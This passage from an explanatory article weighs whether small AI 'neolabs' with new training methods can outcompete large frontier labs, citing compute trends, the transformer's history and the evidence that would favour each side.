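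Baker's firm owns part of SSI, so it would gain if this happened. The reasoning is still sound up to a point, but it depends on the method saving computing power as well as data, which Q Labs' method doesn't. Companies might also use the savings to train larger models or run many more experiments, and they would still need chips to serve their customers. Nvidia seems comfortable with the risk, since it also invested in SSI.

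A neolab that invents a new method might not keep the advantage. Google researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Neolabs can take encouragement from a much smaller company beating one with more computers, but their investors should worry that Google was not the first to make a great success of its own invention. If a neolab's idea leaked, Google or OpenAI could try it with thousands of times as much computing power.

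The large companies might also find the new method themselves. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of certain short research tasks without help. Agents have so far been poor at inventing training techniques, but a model that can solve famous problems in mathematics may soon get better at it.

### What would favour each side?

The clearest evidence for neolabs would be if one of them used a new method to build a model that beat the best frontier models on consistency as well as average performance, on questions its developers had never seen. A model that matched a frontier model at a hundredth of the training cost would be nearly as convincing. If a frontier lab adopted a neolab's method, that would show the research was valuable, but the neolab's investors would benefit only if the neolab had a patent, a licence or a buyer.

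A slowdown at the frontier would help neolabs too. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the best score on its combined index of AI abilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If computing power kept growing at that rate while the scores levelled off, the argument for a new method would be much stronger.

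The large companies' case would be stronger if ordinary language models reached 99 per cent consistency on new visual questions by the end of 2027, or learned safely from their users after release. Either would remove a weakness neolabs are trying to exploit. The case for neolabs would also be weaker if more of them gave up their original methods and sold services based on other companies' models.

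Another proof of a famous theorem would add little evidence, because the models have already proved things nobody had proved before. A higher valuation for a neolab would add even less, since investors can raise the price without learning anything new about the research.
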